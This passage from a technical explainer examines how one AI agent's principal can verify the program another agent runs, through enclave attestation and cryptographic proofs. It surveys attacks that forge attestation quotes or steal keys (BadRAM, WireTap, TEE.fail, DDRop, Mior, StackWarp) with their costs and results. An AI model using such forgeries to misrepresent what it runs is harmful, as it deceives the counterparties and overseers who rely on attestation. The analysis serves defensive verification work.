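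This doesn't help if Bob owns the organization, because he could sign certificates for machines on his own premises. Alice needs an endorsement from a party with no stake in the outcome, such as a large cloud provider, and she has to trust that party to know where its machines are.

### From a measurement to source code

A measurement is 32 bytes long on SGX and 48 on TDX and SEV-SNP, and Alice can't interpret it until she connects it to code. If Bob just tells her which value to expect, a match shows only that he is running the program he intended to run.

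With a *reproducible build*, anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical file. Alice can then read CliqueBot's source, compile it, calculate the measurement on her own computer, and compare it with the one in the quote. Most software doesn't build this way by default, because compilers and packaging tools insert timestamps and folder names or process files in varying order, all of which alter the hash. In a virtual machine, the kernel and every system library must be reproducible too. The checking can be shared, though, because one careful outsider who gets a different result is enough to expose a false claim.

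An *attestable build* lets Alice check that a program came from given source code without compiling it again. The compiler runs inside a TEE, which signs a quote over the hashes of the source code and the finished program. Alice checks the quote and doesn't need an identical build environment, but she has to trust the hardware for the build as well as for the game. The same method could help with quantized models, whose published files rarely include enough information to rebuild them. A TEE could run the quantizer and attest that it made a given file from given source weights.

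Operators can also publish their measurements in a *transparency log* like the one Sigstore keeps for model signatures. If Alice accepts only measurements in the log, Bob can't run a special version for her without leaving a record that other people can examine. An entry in the log doesn't show that a program is harmless.

Alice cannot read the source code for some layers. *Security Model*, which describes a protected service from the AI company Cohere, publishes the build process for the service's virtual machine but notes that some of the hardware vendor's firmware is closed source. Model weights have no readable source. For closed firmware and weights, Alice can at best connect the hash to a file that she or somebody else has tested.

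### Systems in use

AI companies already use attestation to convince customers that the company can't read their data. The customer's phone or computer is the relying party, and the company's server is the attester.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for the customer's own device. Apple's design requirements bar its staff from privileged access to a running server, even during an outage. According to Apple, a device encrypts its request only to servers whose measurements match a release in a public transparency log, and those measurements cover all code on the server. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let outside researchers check the log's consistency, download each release, and run it on a Mac.

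Apple also makes the chips. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a review by a security firm, objects that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. This would hardly trouble Alice if Bob were an Apple customer, but if he were Apple, she would be relying on her opponent to certify itself.

Google's *Private AI Compute* runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips (TPUs), so it raises the same difficulty. In its technical brief, Google describes the TPU platform as "comparable to" a typical TEE and reports that the servers attest to one another before exchanging user data. An external auditor validated the initial design, according to TechInformed's *Google launches Private AI Compute for cloud Gemini with on-device-level privacy*.

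Cohere divides trust among more parties. Its service runs on TDX or SEV-SNP, and Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* names Intel Trust Authority, a service run by the chip maker, as the independent verifier. Cohere lists the cloud provider and itself among the parties that customers need not trust. This is closer to what Alice needs, because the operator, the hardware maker and the host can all be different companies.

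Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out design principles for protecting model weights and user data, along with the security risks. The LessWrong post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* estimates a roughly 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private AI clouds by mid-2027.

### The cost of running a model this way

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) contains the most detailed recent measurements. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, so their results should be replicated independently. They ran each test with protection on and off, changing nothing else, on one server with an Intel Xeon 6767P processor, eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs and TDX.

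| Workload | Loss of speed with protection on |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, one GPU, standard serving software | 34–39% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, one GPU, patched software | Under 1% in most tests |
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), four GPUs | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, eight GPUs | About 3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, eight GPUs, short replies | 14% |
| Training models of 41 and 43 billion parameters, eight GPUs | 11–13% |

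In the MiniMax tests, the model handled 32 requests at a time. Each request had an input of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) and a reply of 2,048 tokens, or 256 in the short-reply test.

The GPU calculates as fast as before, but encrypted communication adds about 12 microseconds to each command from the CPU to the GPU. A 9-billion-parameter model that needed about 185 commands per step should therefore lose about 2.2 milliseconds a step, and the measured loss was 2.28. The large loss in the first row occurs because protection forces the GPU to wait while standard software copies each new token back to the CPU. Without protection, the GPU starts on the next token during the copy. A patch that moves the copying to a separate worker removes nearly all of this loss.

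Loading the weights is also slower. Transfers to the GPU ran at 3.5 gigabytes per second with protection and 51.6 without, so sending 140 gigabytes of weights would take 40 seconds instead of 3. The weights need to be sent only once if they stay on the GPU.

These results broadly agree with those in the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), which reports losses under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and close to zero for one with 70 billion.

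Asad and Grunseid did not time the attestation itself. Sakurai's measurements imply that checking a TDX quote on a local machine takes about 14 milliseconds and checking an SGX quote through Microsoft's online service takes about 120 milliseconds. Neither figure includes the time Bob's server needs to produce and send the quote.

The workload of an agent that reads a long opponent program and answers with a single word is closest to the short-reply test, so its principal should plan for a loss nearer 14% than 3%. The loss also depends on how the operator divides the model among the GPUs. With inputs of about 32,000 tokens and replies of 256, MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14.5% when pairs of GPUs shared each attention calculation and had to exchange the results. Qwen3.5-397B lost 1.9% in a setup that avoided this exchange.

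## Attacks on enclaves and the parties that must be trusted

To rely on a quote, Alice has to trust the companies that design, program, certify and house Bob's server, and each of them can fail her in a different way.

| Party | What Alice relies on it to do | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Design a processor that really isolates enclaves | Other software on the machine can read or change the enclave |
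| Authors of firmware and microcode | Write correct low-level code and sign only that code | Bob attacks from beneath the enclave |
| Whoever provisions the keys | Give each chip a secret key and leave no copy behind | Anyone with a copy can sign quotes |
| Certificate and revocation services | Certify only genuine chips and withdraw leaked keys quickly | Alice accepts a key she should reject |
| Cloud operator | Run the host's software and settings honestly | The host attacks the enclave |
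| Anyone with physical access | Leave the hardware alone | A device inside the machine reads or changes data |

Flaws can also occur in microcode, the processor's internal program, which turns each instruction into steps the hardware can carry out. In February 2025 Google researchers reported that AMD processors used an insecure hash when they checked microcode signatures, so an administrator could load microcode that AMD had not written.

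One company often appears in several rows. Intel designs the chip, writes much of the firmware, supplies the enclave that signs quotes, and certifies the keys, so a mistake at Intel can affect four rows at once.

The last two rows matter most in a game. Chip makers built server TEEs for customers who run programs on a cloud provider's machines and don't want the provider to see their data. Such a provider has staff to supervise and a reputation to lose. Bob, however, may own his server, which would make him both the operator and the person with physical access. He could then work on the machine for weeks, and since the enclave would be his own, there would be no victim to notice the tampering. Unless Bob can show that somebody else houses the machine, Alice should assume that he can open it.

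### What a successful attack gives Bob

Some attacks leak an enclave's secrets. CliqueBot's text is public, but its encrypted channel depends on a private key. If Bob reads that key, he can impersonate the enclave to Alice and defect, even though CliqueBot ran exactly as written. If Alice's agent runs on a server that Bob controls, a leak could also let him see her random number in Kalai and colleagues' lottery before he picks his.

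Other attacks change how the program runs. Bob loads the genuine CliqueBot, obtains a genuine quote, and then makes the program skip its comparison or return the wrong answer. The measurement is still correct because it was taken at launch.

The theft of an attestation key is the worst outcome for Alice, because Bob then doesn't need an enclave. On an ordinary computer, he can run a program that always defects, generate a channel key, and write a quote that he signs with the stolen key. The quote reports CliqueBot's measurement, up-to-date firmware, and debug mode off, and it includes the hash of his own public key with Alice's nonce. All of Alice's checks succeed even though CliqueBot never ran, because the nonce is fresh and the channel leads to the holder of the private key, who is Bob.

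A leak or an altered execution helps Bob only on a machine that runs the program, and he usually has to repeat the attack for the next game. A stolen attestation key works for any program and any number of games until the manufacturer revokes it, and Bob can sell copies. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, notes that a verifier can't tell which quotes came from the thief.

Several recent attacks achieve nearly the same result without stealing the key, by overwriting the recorded measurement so that genuine hardware signs a false report. Bob needs the compromised machine for each false report, but Alice is no more likely to notice than if he had stolen the key.

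### Early key thefts from Intel SGX

Van Bulck and colleagues showed early in SGX's history that an attacker could steal attestation keys. Their 2018 attack, Foreshadow, extracted the attestation key from Intel's own quoting enclave using only software on the same machine. It exploited speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before it is known whether they are needed and leaves traces of the discarded work in its cache. To protect owners' privacy, Intel's signature scheme at the time hid which chip had signed a quote, so a single stolen key cast doubt on quotes from every other chip. Intel released microcode updates and renewed its keys.

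In 2020 van Schaik and colleagues published SGAxe, which again extracted attestation keys through the processor's cache, this time from machines with the Foreshadow fixes installed. Intel responded with more microcode updates. Neither Foreshadow nor SGAxe needed special equipment.

### Attacks on the memory

More recent attacks steal keys through the memory modules, which sit outside the processor. Server TEEs encrypt what they store there, but they take two shortcuts to protect very large memories. The encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. It also lacks *freshness*, so the processor can't check whether the ciphertext it reads back is the latest version. In a doctoral thesis, Wilke shows that watching the ciphertexts for changes can reveal information about the data.

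Five attacks since 2024 exploit these shortcuts or the way the processor addresses its memory. The attacker generally needs control of the host's software and at least brief physical access to a memory module, both of which Bob has on his own server.

| Attack | Cost of parts | Affected products | Most serious result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | Under $10 | AMD SEV-SNP; only minor leaks on Intel | Forged attestation |
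| Battering RAM (2025) | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Reading and writing protected memory |
| WireTap (2025) | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Stolen attestation key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Stolen attestation keys |
| DDRop (2026) | $159 | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Forged measurement on TDX |

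BadRAM tampers with a small chip on the memory module that reports the module's size to the processor. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers doubled the apparent size so that two addresses led to the same location, which let the host reach protected data through the unprotected address. On Intel's SGX and TDX, the method exposed only write patterns, not the data, according to heise's *BadRAM*. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* rates the flaw as medium, 5.3 out of 10. It adds that an attacker might not need physical access if the memory module doesn't comply with the standard or if the attacker controls the machine's BIOS updates. AMD added a startup check for duplicate addresses, which Intel already had.

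Battering RAM bypasses that check. Its *interposer*, a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module, behaves normally while the machine boots, then redirects addresses "with just a flip of a switch", according to the researchers (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). Intel acknowledges that the attack can read and write SGX-protected memory at will and could let an attacker reach attestation keys.

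WireTap only observes encrypted data and does not alter it. Because the encryption is deterministic, the researchers could build a dictionary that maps ciphertexts to data. They used it to recover an SGX attestation key "from a machine in fully trusted status", according to their statement in The Hacker News (2025). SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that this took less than 45 minutes. Alice could have checked that machine's firmware version and revocation status and found nothing wrong.

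Both of these attacks worked on DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail extended WireTap's method to DDR5, which current servers use. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6 as affected. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attack worked on AMD even with Ciphertext Hiding, which keeps the host's software from reading the encrypted memory. On Intel, SGX and TDX both depend on one Intel enclave in each machine, which holds a key that certifies the quote-signing keys. With that key, the TEE.fail team could certify its own signing keys and sign any SGX or TDX report outside any enclave.

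*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) lists NVIDIA's confidential mode among the defeated systems. Alice learns about the model only through the CPU's quote, so even a genuine GPU report does not help her if Bob has forged that quote.

DDR5's design blocks Battering RAM's redirection. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) instead makes the memory module discard chosen writes without the processor detecting it. The processor then reads the old contents and decrypts them without an error, because the encryption doesn't check that they are current. Unlike earlier DDR5 interposers, this one runs at full memory speed, so a slowdown doesn't reveal it. The $159 cost covers parts when building ten, and excludes labor and research.

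On TDX, dropped writes let the researchers take over the tables that map a virtual machine's memory. In TDX's default mode, they switched another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory, and restored the original state so that its attestation still looked normal. Each attempt had a 50% chance of working. They also started their own virtual machine with software of their choice and replaced its launch measurement with that of a legitimate virtual machine. Intel's module then issued a valid report containing the false measurement.

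TDX's stricter memory-protection mode, called cryptographic integrity, protects cloud customers by stopping an attacker from tampering with memory encrypted under somebody else's key. But Bob's virtual machine and its records use his own key, so the mode doesn't stop him from forging his own measurement, and Alice gains little from it.

DDRop had a more limited effect on AMD than on Intel, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the team behind the attack is releasing its board designs, firmware and attack code, so later users won't have to repeat the research.

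### Attacks that need only software

Several attacks published in 2025 and 2026 don't require opening the machine, and most target AMD. SEV-SNP keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each page of memory, and a separate security processor fills in the table when the server starts. *RMPocalypse* (2025) attacked that table and broke the protection on every AMD processor generation that supports SEV-SNP. In April 2026 researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, which misdirects the security processor's writes so that the table never takes effect. A malicious host can then read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware reports that Fabricked has a 100% success rate.

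The ETH Zurich team found another way to do this a few months later. In *Mior* (2026), the attacker redirects the security processor's reads and writes from memory to a device they control. The startup checks pass even though the real table stays empty, so the host can forge valid reports. The attacker must control the BIOS and the hypervisor, which is the host software that runs virtual machines. The project's website lists two more attacks, BreakFAST and Staleus, which can both open a protected virtual machine for debugging.

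StackWarp, an attack developed at the CISPA research center in Germany, alters a program's execution by shifting the pointer that the program uses to track its place and its temporary data. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports that the researchers could run their own code inside a protected machine and recover an RSA private key from a single faulty signature. Bob could therefore use StackWarp either to change CliqueBot's answer or to steal its channel key.

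AMD rated StackWarp medium severity, 4.6 out of 10. Such scores are lower when an attack requires administrator rights, because most attackers have to obtain those rights first. Bob already has them, so the scores understate the danger to Alice.

*SKYFALL*, also from 2026, describes an attack that lets privileged software recover remnants of a protected virtual machine's data from the processor's cache. The researchers also used it to recover decrypted microcode. The Hacker News covers both attacks in *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). Only Mior can change memory or forge reports.

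TDXRay targets Intel and records which memory locations a virtual machine uses, without reading the protected data. When a language model splits a prompt into tokens, the locations it uses depend on the words, and the researchers reliably recovered users' prompts from a single recording. The attack wouldn't help Bob fake his own program, but it would be a problem for Alice if her agent ran on his server and held instructions she wanted to keep secret.

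### What the vendors promise

AMD and Intel treat attacks that use an interposer as outside their *threat model*, the published statement of which attackers a product should resist. For this reason, AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, its reply to the Battering RAM team, announces no mitigation. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) responds to TEE.fail in the same way. Intel takes a similar view of WireTap and Battering RAM, and both companies repeated their position after DDRop.

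The exclusion also covers some software attacks. In *TDXRay*, AMD classes the techniques in that research as known, documented and out of scope, and advises developers to write programs whose memory use doesn't depend on secret data.

The vendors have a reasonable case. They published the limits of their products, and a large cloud provider can guard its buildings. Protection against an attacker with a laboratory and unlimited time would cost far more, and most customers worry about remote hackers or a curious administrator.

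Schneier replies that secure enclaves are supposed to protect against physical access. De Meulemeester and colleagues note that vendors sell the technology as protection even from the cloud provider, whose staff have physical access to the servers. Their interposer requires one brief period of access to the hardware. A technician or contractor could install it, someone could tamper with the hardware during shipping, or a government could compel access. The dispute is partly about marketing, since a customer who hears that even the provider can't see her data is unlikely to look for an exception in a technical paper.

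The published threat models matter more to Alice than the marketing. If Bob owns the server, she wants the hardware to resist him, but AMD and Intel exclude an attacker in his position from their threat models. They don't claim that a quote from a machine on his premises is reliable evidence against him, and the attacks above show why.

### Services that relied on enclaves

Some blockchain networks were already in Alice's position, because they let outside operators run servers and use attestation to decide which servers receive secret keys. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* discusses the consequences for Phala and Secret, which run confidential smart contracts, and for Crust, a storage network. An operator with a stolen SGX key could present a fake enclave to such a network and receive data meant only for genuine enclaves. Hacken, a blockchain security firm, warns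 that the risk extends to any protocol that uses SGX attestation to release secrets or choose committee members.

Consumer services have more protection, because the company that runs the service normally controls the building too, but they can still fail in other ways. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on diversion attacks, the silent redirection that Sakurai also discusses. The researchers tested seven ways to tie attestation evidence to a connection, and none prevented the attack. The affected systems include Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Contrast, from the German company Edgeless Systems.

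In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), writing for the digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argue that enclaves haven't resolved the tension between AI features and private messaging. End-to-end encryption gives mathematical guarantees that hold no matter who owns the server between two phones, whereas an enclave's guarantee depends on the server's hardware.

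### Patches and revocation

A patch can stop a software attack, and Alice can reject machines without it by checking the firmware version in the quote. But patches take time to reach everyone. AMD released microcode against StackWarp in July and October 2025, before the flaw became public in January 2026, but scheduled fixes for some embedded processors for April 2026. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes for another flaw, which let attackers run code in the SEV firmware, with dates from November 10, 2025 to April 13, 2026, depending on the processor.

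The fixes for Mior were incomplete when the attack became widely known. According to The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing*, AMD lists SEV firmware dated August 12, 2026, but planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware only in December, about a month after the November announcement. Server makers must then produce their own updates. Until they do, Alice can either refuse quotes from every affected machine, including those of honest opponents, or accept some risk that Bob has forged his.

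Revocation helps with a stolen key only if someone discovers the theft. Bob would keep quiet, so the key would stay off the revocation list. The manufacturer could replace the keys of an entire processor generation, as Intel did after Foreshadow. That works if a patch has closed the leak, but it does little against an interposer, because Bob could use the same device to extract the replacement key from the same chip.

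### Machines in known data centers

Alice could instead accept quotes only from machines that a reputable provider houses. In Sakurai's scheme, for example, an organization certifies the identifier of each processor it operates. This works well against a stolen key if quotes identify the chip, as current server quotes can. Bob's key comes from the chip on his desk, which isn't on the provider's list. Alice would reject a measurement that he forged with DDRop at home for the same reason.

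Checking quotes against a list of the provider's chips fails if a key leaks from a chip on the list. One dishonest technician at the provider could extract such a key, and Bob could then sign quotes anywhere that appear to come from the data center. Alice would see nothing unusual, because the key identifies the listed chip. She also has to trust the provider's administrators, who control the hypervisor and the BIOS and could mount an attack such as Mior.

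With this remedy, Alice relies on a third party that has little reason to help Bob cheat, instead of relying on the hardware to be tamper-proof. That may be a good trade when the stakes are ordinary, and she can make it without waiting for new chips. It does not work when both players are states that distrust every available provider.

### Quotes from more than one vendor

Alice could ask Bob to run CliqueBot on both an Intel and an AMD server, and she could accept a move only if both enclaves sign it. Bob would then have to defeat both systems.

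How much this helps depends on whether the same attacker can break both. Suppose Bob has a 10% chance of being able to forge each vendor's quote. If the chances are independent, he has a 1% chance of being able to forge both. If the same skills and equipment work on both, the chance stays close to 10%. The evidence points toward the second case, since Intel's and AMD's server designs both lack freshness and TEE.fail extracted keys from both with one method. Bob could also combine different attacks, for example DDRop on the Intel machine and Mior on an unpatched AMD one.

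An attacker who can forge an Intel processor's attestation quote doesn't also have to forge the report from an NVIDIA GPU in the same server, so the two aren't independent confirmations.

### Tamper-evident enclosures

An interposer needs access to the memory slot, so a sealed case could keep it out. A seal that shows damage may be enough for an inspector who visits the server. Alice checks the machine over a network and can't see a broken seal, so she needs a case with sensors that detect when somebody opens it and trigger the erasure of the attestation key. The machine can then no longer produce valid quotes. Banks already use hardware security modules that protect their keys this way.

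A case around a whole AI server is harder to build than one around a small module, because it has to let out far more heat and operators regularly replace failed parts. When a memory module fails, either the owner has to discard the server, or a technician has to open the case, repair the server and install new keys, which makes the technician another party Alice has to trust. The case also has to be in place before Bob receives the machine. It doesn't stop StackWarp, Mior or any other attack that comes through the host's software.

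### Purpose-built hardware

Chip designers could repair the weaknesses in the memory directly. A processor can provide freshness by keeping a Merkle tree over its memory, storing the root on the chip, and checking the path on each read. If an interposer dropped a write, the old data would no longer match the root. Early versions of SGX used such a tree for a small protected memory. Protecting a terabyte is much harder, because a simple binary tree over 2⁴⁰ bytes in 64-byte blocks has 34 levels. Wider trees and caching reduce the work, but the remaining overhead explains why server designs left freshness out. Placing the memory in the same package as the processor would remove the exposed connection, but it limits how much memory a server can have and prevents modules from being replaced.

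The proposals for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) by Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple would add a separate guarantee processor to AI hardware, which monitors and can restrict what the AI chip does. A tamper-resistant enclosure would surround both. The design and its software would be open to inspection, and the parties could update the rules. The proposals are mainly meant to let companies or governments verify agreements about large AI systems, but such hardware could also attest to the model an agent runs.

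FlexHEG addresses two of Alice's difficulties that patches can't. She could have experts examine the firmware, and Bob's ownership of the machine would no longer give him easy access to its memory. She would still depend on the factory, because publishing a design doesn't show that a particular chip follows it. Somebody she trusts has to inspect samples and supervise the installation of the keys. The enclosure would also have to withstand years of attacks by well-funded adversaries, who can practice on units they have bought. For players who meet today, a machine in a disinterested provider's data center is more practical, while attestation from Bob's own server remains weak evidence even with every patch installed.

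## Cryptographic proofs that a computation was done correctly

With a cryptographic proof of computation, Alice could accept a move computed on a server in Bob's own basement. Bob sends the move with a proof file, which Alice checks with a program on her own computer. If the check succeeds, the move is what CliqueBot outputs on the input she sees, whatever hardware Bob used and however he tampered with it. She no longer relies on a chip maker, but she still relies on the mathematics behind the proof, a hash function and the people who wrote the proof software.

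The relay trick that defeats a careless check of a quote is harmless here, because a proof that Bob forwards from somebody else's machine still contains CliqueBot's move for that input.

### Checking a matrix product with a random vector

Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices. In the 1970s Rūsiņš Freivalds found that checking such a product takes far less work than computing it. For example, the product of A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]] is [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. Suppose Bob reports C = [[19, 22], [43, 51]], with 51 in place of 50. To check C, Alice picks a vector r, computes Br and then A(Br), and compares the result with Cr.

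| r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Alice catches the error |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Alice misses it |

The two results differ by the second coordinate of r, so Alice misses the error only if that coordinate is 0. Proof systems calculate in a *field* of p elements, here the integers from 0 to p − 1 with arithmetic modulo a prime p. If Alice draws each coordinate of r at random from this field, she misses the error with probability 1/p.

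Other errors are no harder to catch. If an entry of C is wrong, then once Alice has drawn every coordinate of r except the one that multiplies that entry, only one value of the remaining coordinate makes the errors in that row cancel. She therefore misses a false product with probability at most 1/p, which is below one in two billion for the 31-bit primes that many recent systems use. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, computing the product the usual way takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the check takes about 50 million.

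Bob must fix C before he sees r. If he knew that Alice would use (2, 3), he could report (46, 48) as the second row instead of (43, 50), because both give 236. The true values must also stay below p. If p were 23, then 50 and 27 would count as the same number, so Bob could replace 50 with 27 and pass the check with every vector.

Freivalds' check covers only matrix products, and Alice needs the matrices to run it. *Succinct proofs* extend the idea to whole programs. They are much smaller than the computation, and Alice can check them without having the weights.

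### From a program to equations

Bob first turns the program into equations over the field. CliqueBot's decision needs only two. Let d be the difference between the hash of the opponent's text and the hash of CliqueBot's own text, both written as numbers in a field large enough to hold them. Let c be the move, 1 for cooperate and 0 for defect. Bob also supplies a helper value i, and the equations are

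- d × c = 0
- d × i = 1 − c

If the texts match, d is 0 and the second equation forces c to be 1. If they differ, the first equation forces c to be 0, and Bob satisfies the second by setting i to 1/d. A full proof also needs equations for the hashes. The values that satisfy all the equations, including every intermediate result, are the *witness*.

A useful proof system has three properties. *Completeness* means that an honest prover can convince the checker of a true statement. *Soundness* means that a dishonest prover has only a negligible chance of convincing the checker of a false one. *Zero knowledge* means that the checker learns nothing except that the statement is true. *ZKBoost* (2026), on proofs of training, requires a stronger form of soundness, *knowledge soundness*, under which a prover who passes the check must have a valid witness. This matters for hashes because some file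 almost certainly matches any given 256-bit string. A proof that a matching file exists would therefore tell Alice nothing, so Bob has to prove that he has one.

### The sum-check protocol

A neural network produces billions of equations, and Alice can't check them one at a time. Instead, she can multiply the error in each equation by its own random number and check whether the total is zero. If even one equation has an error, the total is zero with probability 1/p, by the same reasoning as in Freivalds' check. But computing the total herself would take as long as checking every equation. The *sum-check protocol* lets Bob compute it and Alice verify his answer.

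The correct entry 50 in the matrix product is the sum 3 × 6 + 4 × 8. The polynomial a(x) = 3 + x represents the row (3, 4), and b(x) = 6 + 2x represents the column (6, 8), with x = 0 giving the first entry of each and x = 1 the second. So 50 is the sum of a(x)b(x) = 2x² + 12x + 18 over x = 0 and x = 1.

1. Bob claims a sum S and sends a polynomial h(x), which he says equals a(x)b(x).
2. Alice checks that h(0) + h(1) = S.
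3. Alice draws a random r and checks that h(r) = a(r)b(r).

If Bob claims 51, he can't send the true polynomial, because it fails step 2. He might send 2x² + 13x + 18, which gives 18 + 33 = 51. If Alice then draws r = 5, his polynomial gives 133, but a(5)b(5) is 8 × 16 = 128. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at two points at most, so Bob's false claim goes undetected with probability at most 2/p.

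A row of 4,096 entries needs 12 variables, each 0 or 1, instead of the single x. In the first round, Bob sums over the last 11 variables and sends Alice the resulting polynomial in the first variable. Alice checks it and replaces that variable with a random number, which halves the number of terms in the sum. After 12 rounds, she needs only the values of a and b at one random point. If Bob cheats, his chance of escaping detection is at most 24/p.

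Alice doesn't need the weights for the last step either, because Bob committed to them beforehand and can prove what value the commitment gives at her random point. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes two common kinds of commitment. One is a Merkle tree over an encoded version of the data, and the other combines millions of points on an elliptic curve, much as a Pedersen commitment combines powers of g and h. Many systems chain sum-checks through the network from the last layer to the first, which turns each claim about a layer's output into a claim about its input.

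### Replacing Alice's challenges with a hash

The protocol described so far needs Alice online to draw random numbers. This is practical for CliqueBot but not for a large model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a prover for language models that goes through several thousand rounds for each of a model's 64 layers. If each layer took 3,000 rounds and each round took 50 milliseconds to cross the network, Alice and Bob would exchange messages for more than two and a half hours.

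The *Fiat-Shamir transform*, which Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir published in 1986, removes the exchange. Bob hashes the statement and everything he would have sent so far, and uses the result as the next challenge. He can't tailor a message to the challenge, because changing the message changes the challenge. Alice recomputes the hashes when she checks the proof, and anyone else can do the same later.

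The drawback is that Bob can now test ways to cheat in private. In an interactive proof, a cheat with a one-in-two-billion chance of success would almost certainly expose him, but now he can try billions of variants and send only the one that works. Solberg therefore draws challenges from larger fields, the smaller of which has about 2¹²⁴ elements, and calculates a total soundness error of 2⁻¹⁰³. This figure includes the added protection of a puzzle that takes about a billion hash attempts to solve, and it assumes that the hash behaves like a truly random function.

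### Why neural networks are expensive to prove

Proving that ordinary code ran correctly takes little compute. Solberg proved 65,536 steps of the hash function BLAKE3 in 0.16 seconds, not counting a final proof, which many such blocks of steps can share. Those steps are enough to hash nearly four megabytes of text, far more than CliqueBot needs.

Neural network computations are much harder to prove. Xia and colleagues point out that AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, but proofs use numbers of 31 to 256 bits, which leaves the chips' fastest circuits mostly idle. The witness is also far larger than the model, because it includes every intermediate value. For one sequence of 16,384 tokens through a 32-billion-parameter model, Solberg's prover commits to about 600 billion numbers, which would fill several terabytes. The prover therefore handles one layer at a time and recomputes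 values it can't store.

Nonlinear functions such as the exponential are hard to express as additions and multiplications. A *lookup argument* avoids this by using a public table of every valid pair of input and output. Bob proves that each pair he used is in the table. *Jolt Atlas* (Benno, Centelles and colleagues, 2026) applies lookups directly to the operations in ONNX, a common file format for models, instead of imitating a processor's instructions.

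One widely used method turns the lookups into a sum of fractions. Suppose Bob looked up 3, 3 and 7 in a table that contains 1, 3, 7 and 9. (A random combination turns each input-output pair into a single number.) He states how often he used each entry, and Alice checks at a random Z that

1/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 7) = 2/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 7).

If he had used 5, the left side would include 1/(Z − 5), and no table entry could produce a matching term on the right. But if he used 5 exactly p times, the terms would add up to p/(Z − 5), which is 0 modulo p, and the false value would go undetected. This could happen with a 31-bit prime, because a 4,096-token proof in Solberg's system makes about 108 billion lookups. The system therefore splits them into 103 groups, each with fewer than p lookups.

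### A proof about the converted model

Proofs need exact arithmetic, but most models run on floating-point numbers, which computers round after each operation. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result, which can change a token and therefore the text that follows it. Proof systems therefore usually replace the model with an integer version in which every rounding step has exactly one correct answer.

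The proof then covers only the integer version. Solberg found that the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text, compared with 95.5% for a common 8-bit version. Test scores fell less, from 83.2% to 81.8% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and from 88.6% to 88.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. An agent that answers with one word could still cooperate in the original version and defect in the integer one. Alice should therefore study the integer version, and Bob must play the move it produces.

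Conversion can also prevent the mismatched hashes that Liu and Tsai found in quantized models. Solberg's converter is deterministic, so anyone can recompute the commitment from an open model. Two principals who start from the same weights and use the same settings get the same root, so their copies of CliqueBot would recognize each other.

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to avoid conversion by proving responses from models that run in their usual number formats. Calibration on five models produced no false rejections in 1.85 million blocks of matrix work, and the system passed all 14 of Song's cheating tests. But proving took 450 seconds for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. The paper is a preprint by an independent researcher, and others have yet to confirm its results.

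### What the proofs cost

The table lists zkLLM, the leading result of 2024, and some of the best results since. Xia and colleagues collected the figures for the first four systems from the systems' developers. Solberg reports the Sable measurements and quotes those for FlashProve, a system from Anthropic. A dash means neither comparison gives the figure.

| System | Model and input | Hardware | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
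|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Peer-reviewed** | | | | | |
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters, 2,048 tokens | One A100 GPU | 803 s | Under 200 kB | – |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2, 0.12 billion, probably 32 tokens | 16-core CPU | 21.8 s | – | – |
| **Preprints and vendors' own figures** | | | | | |
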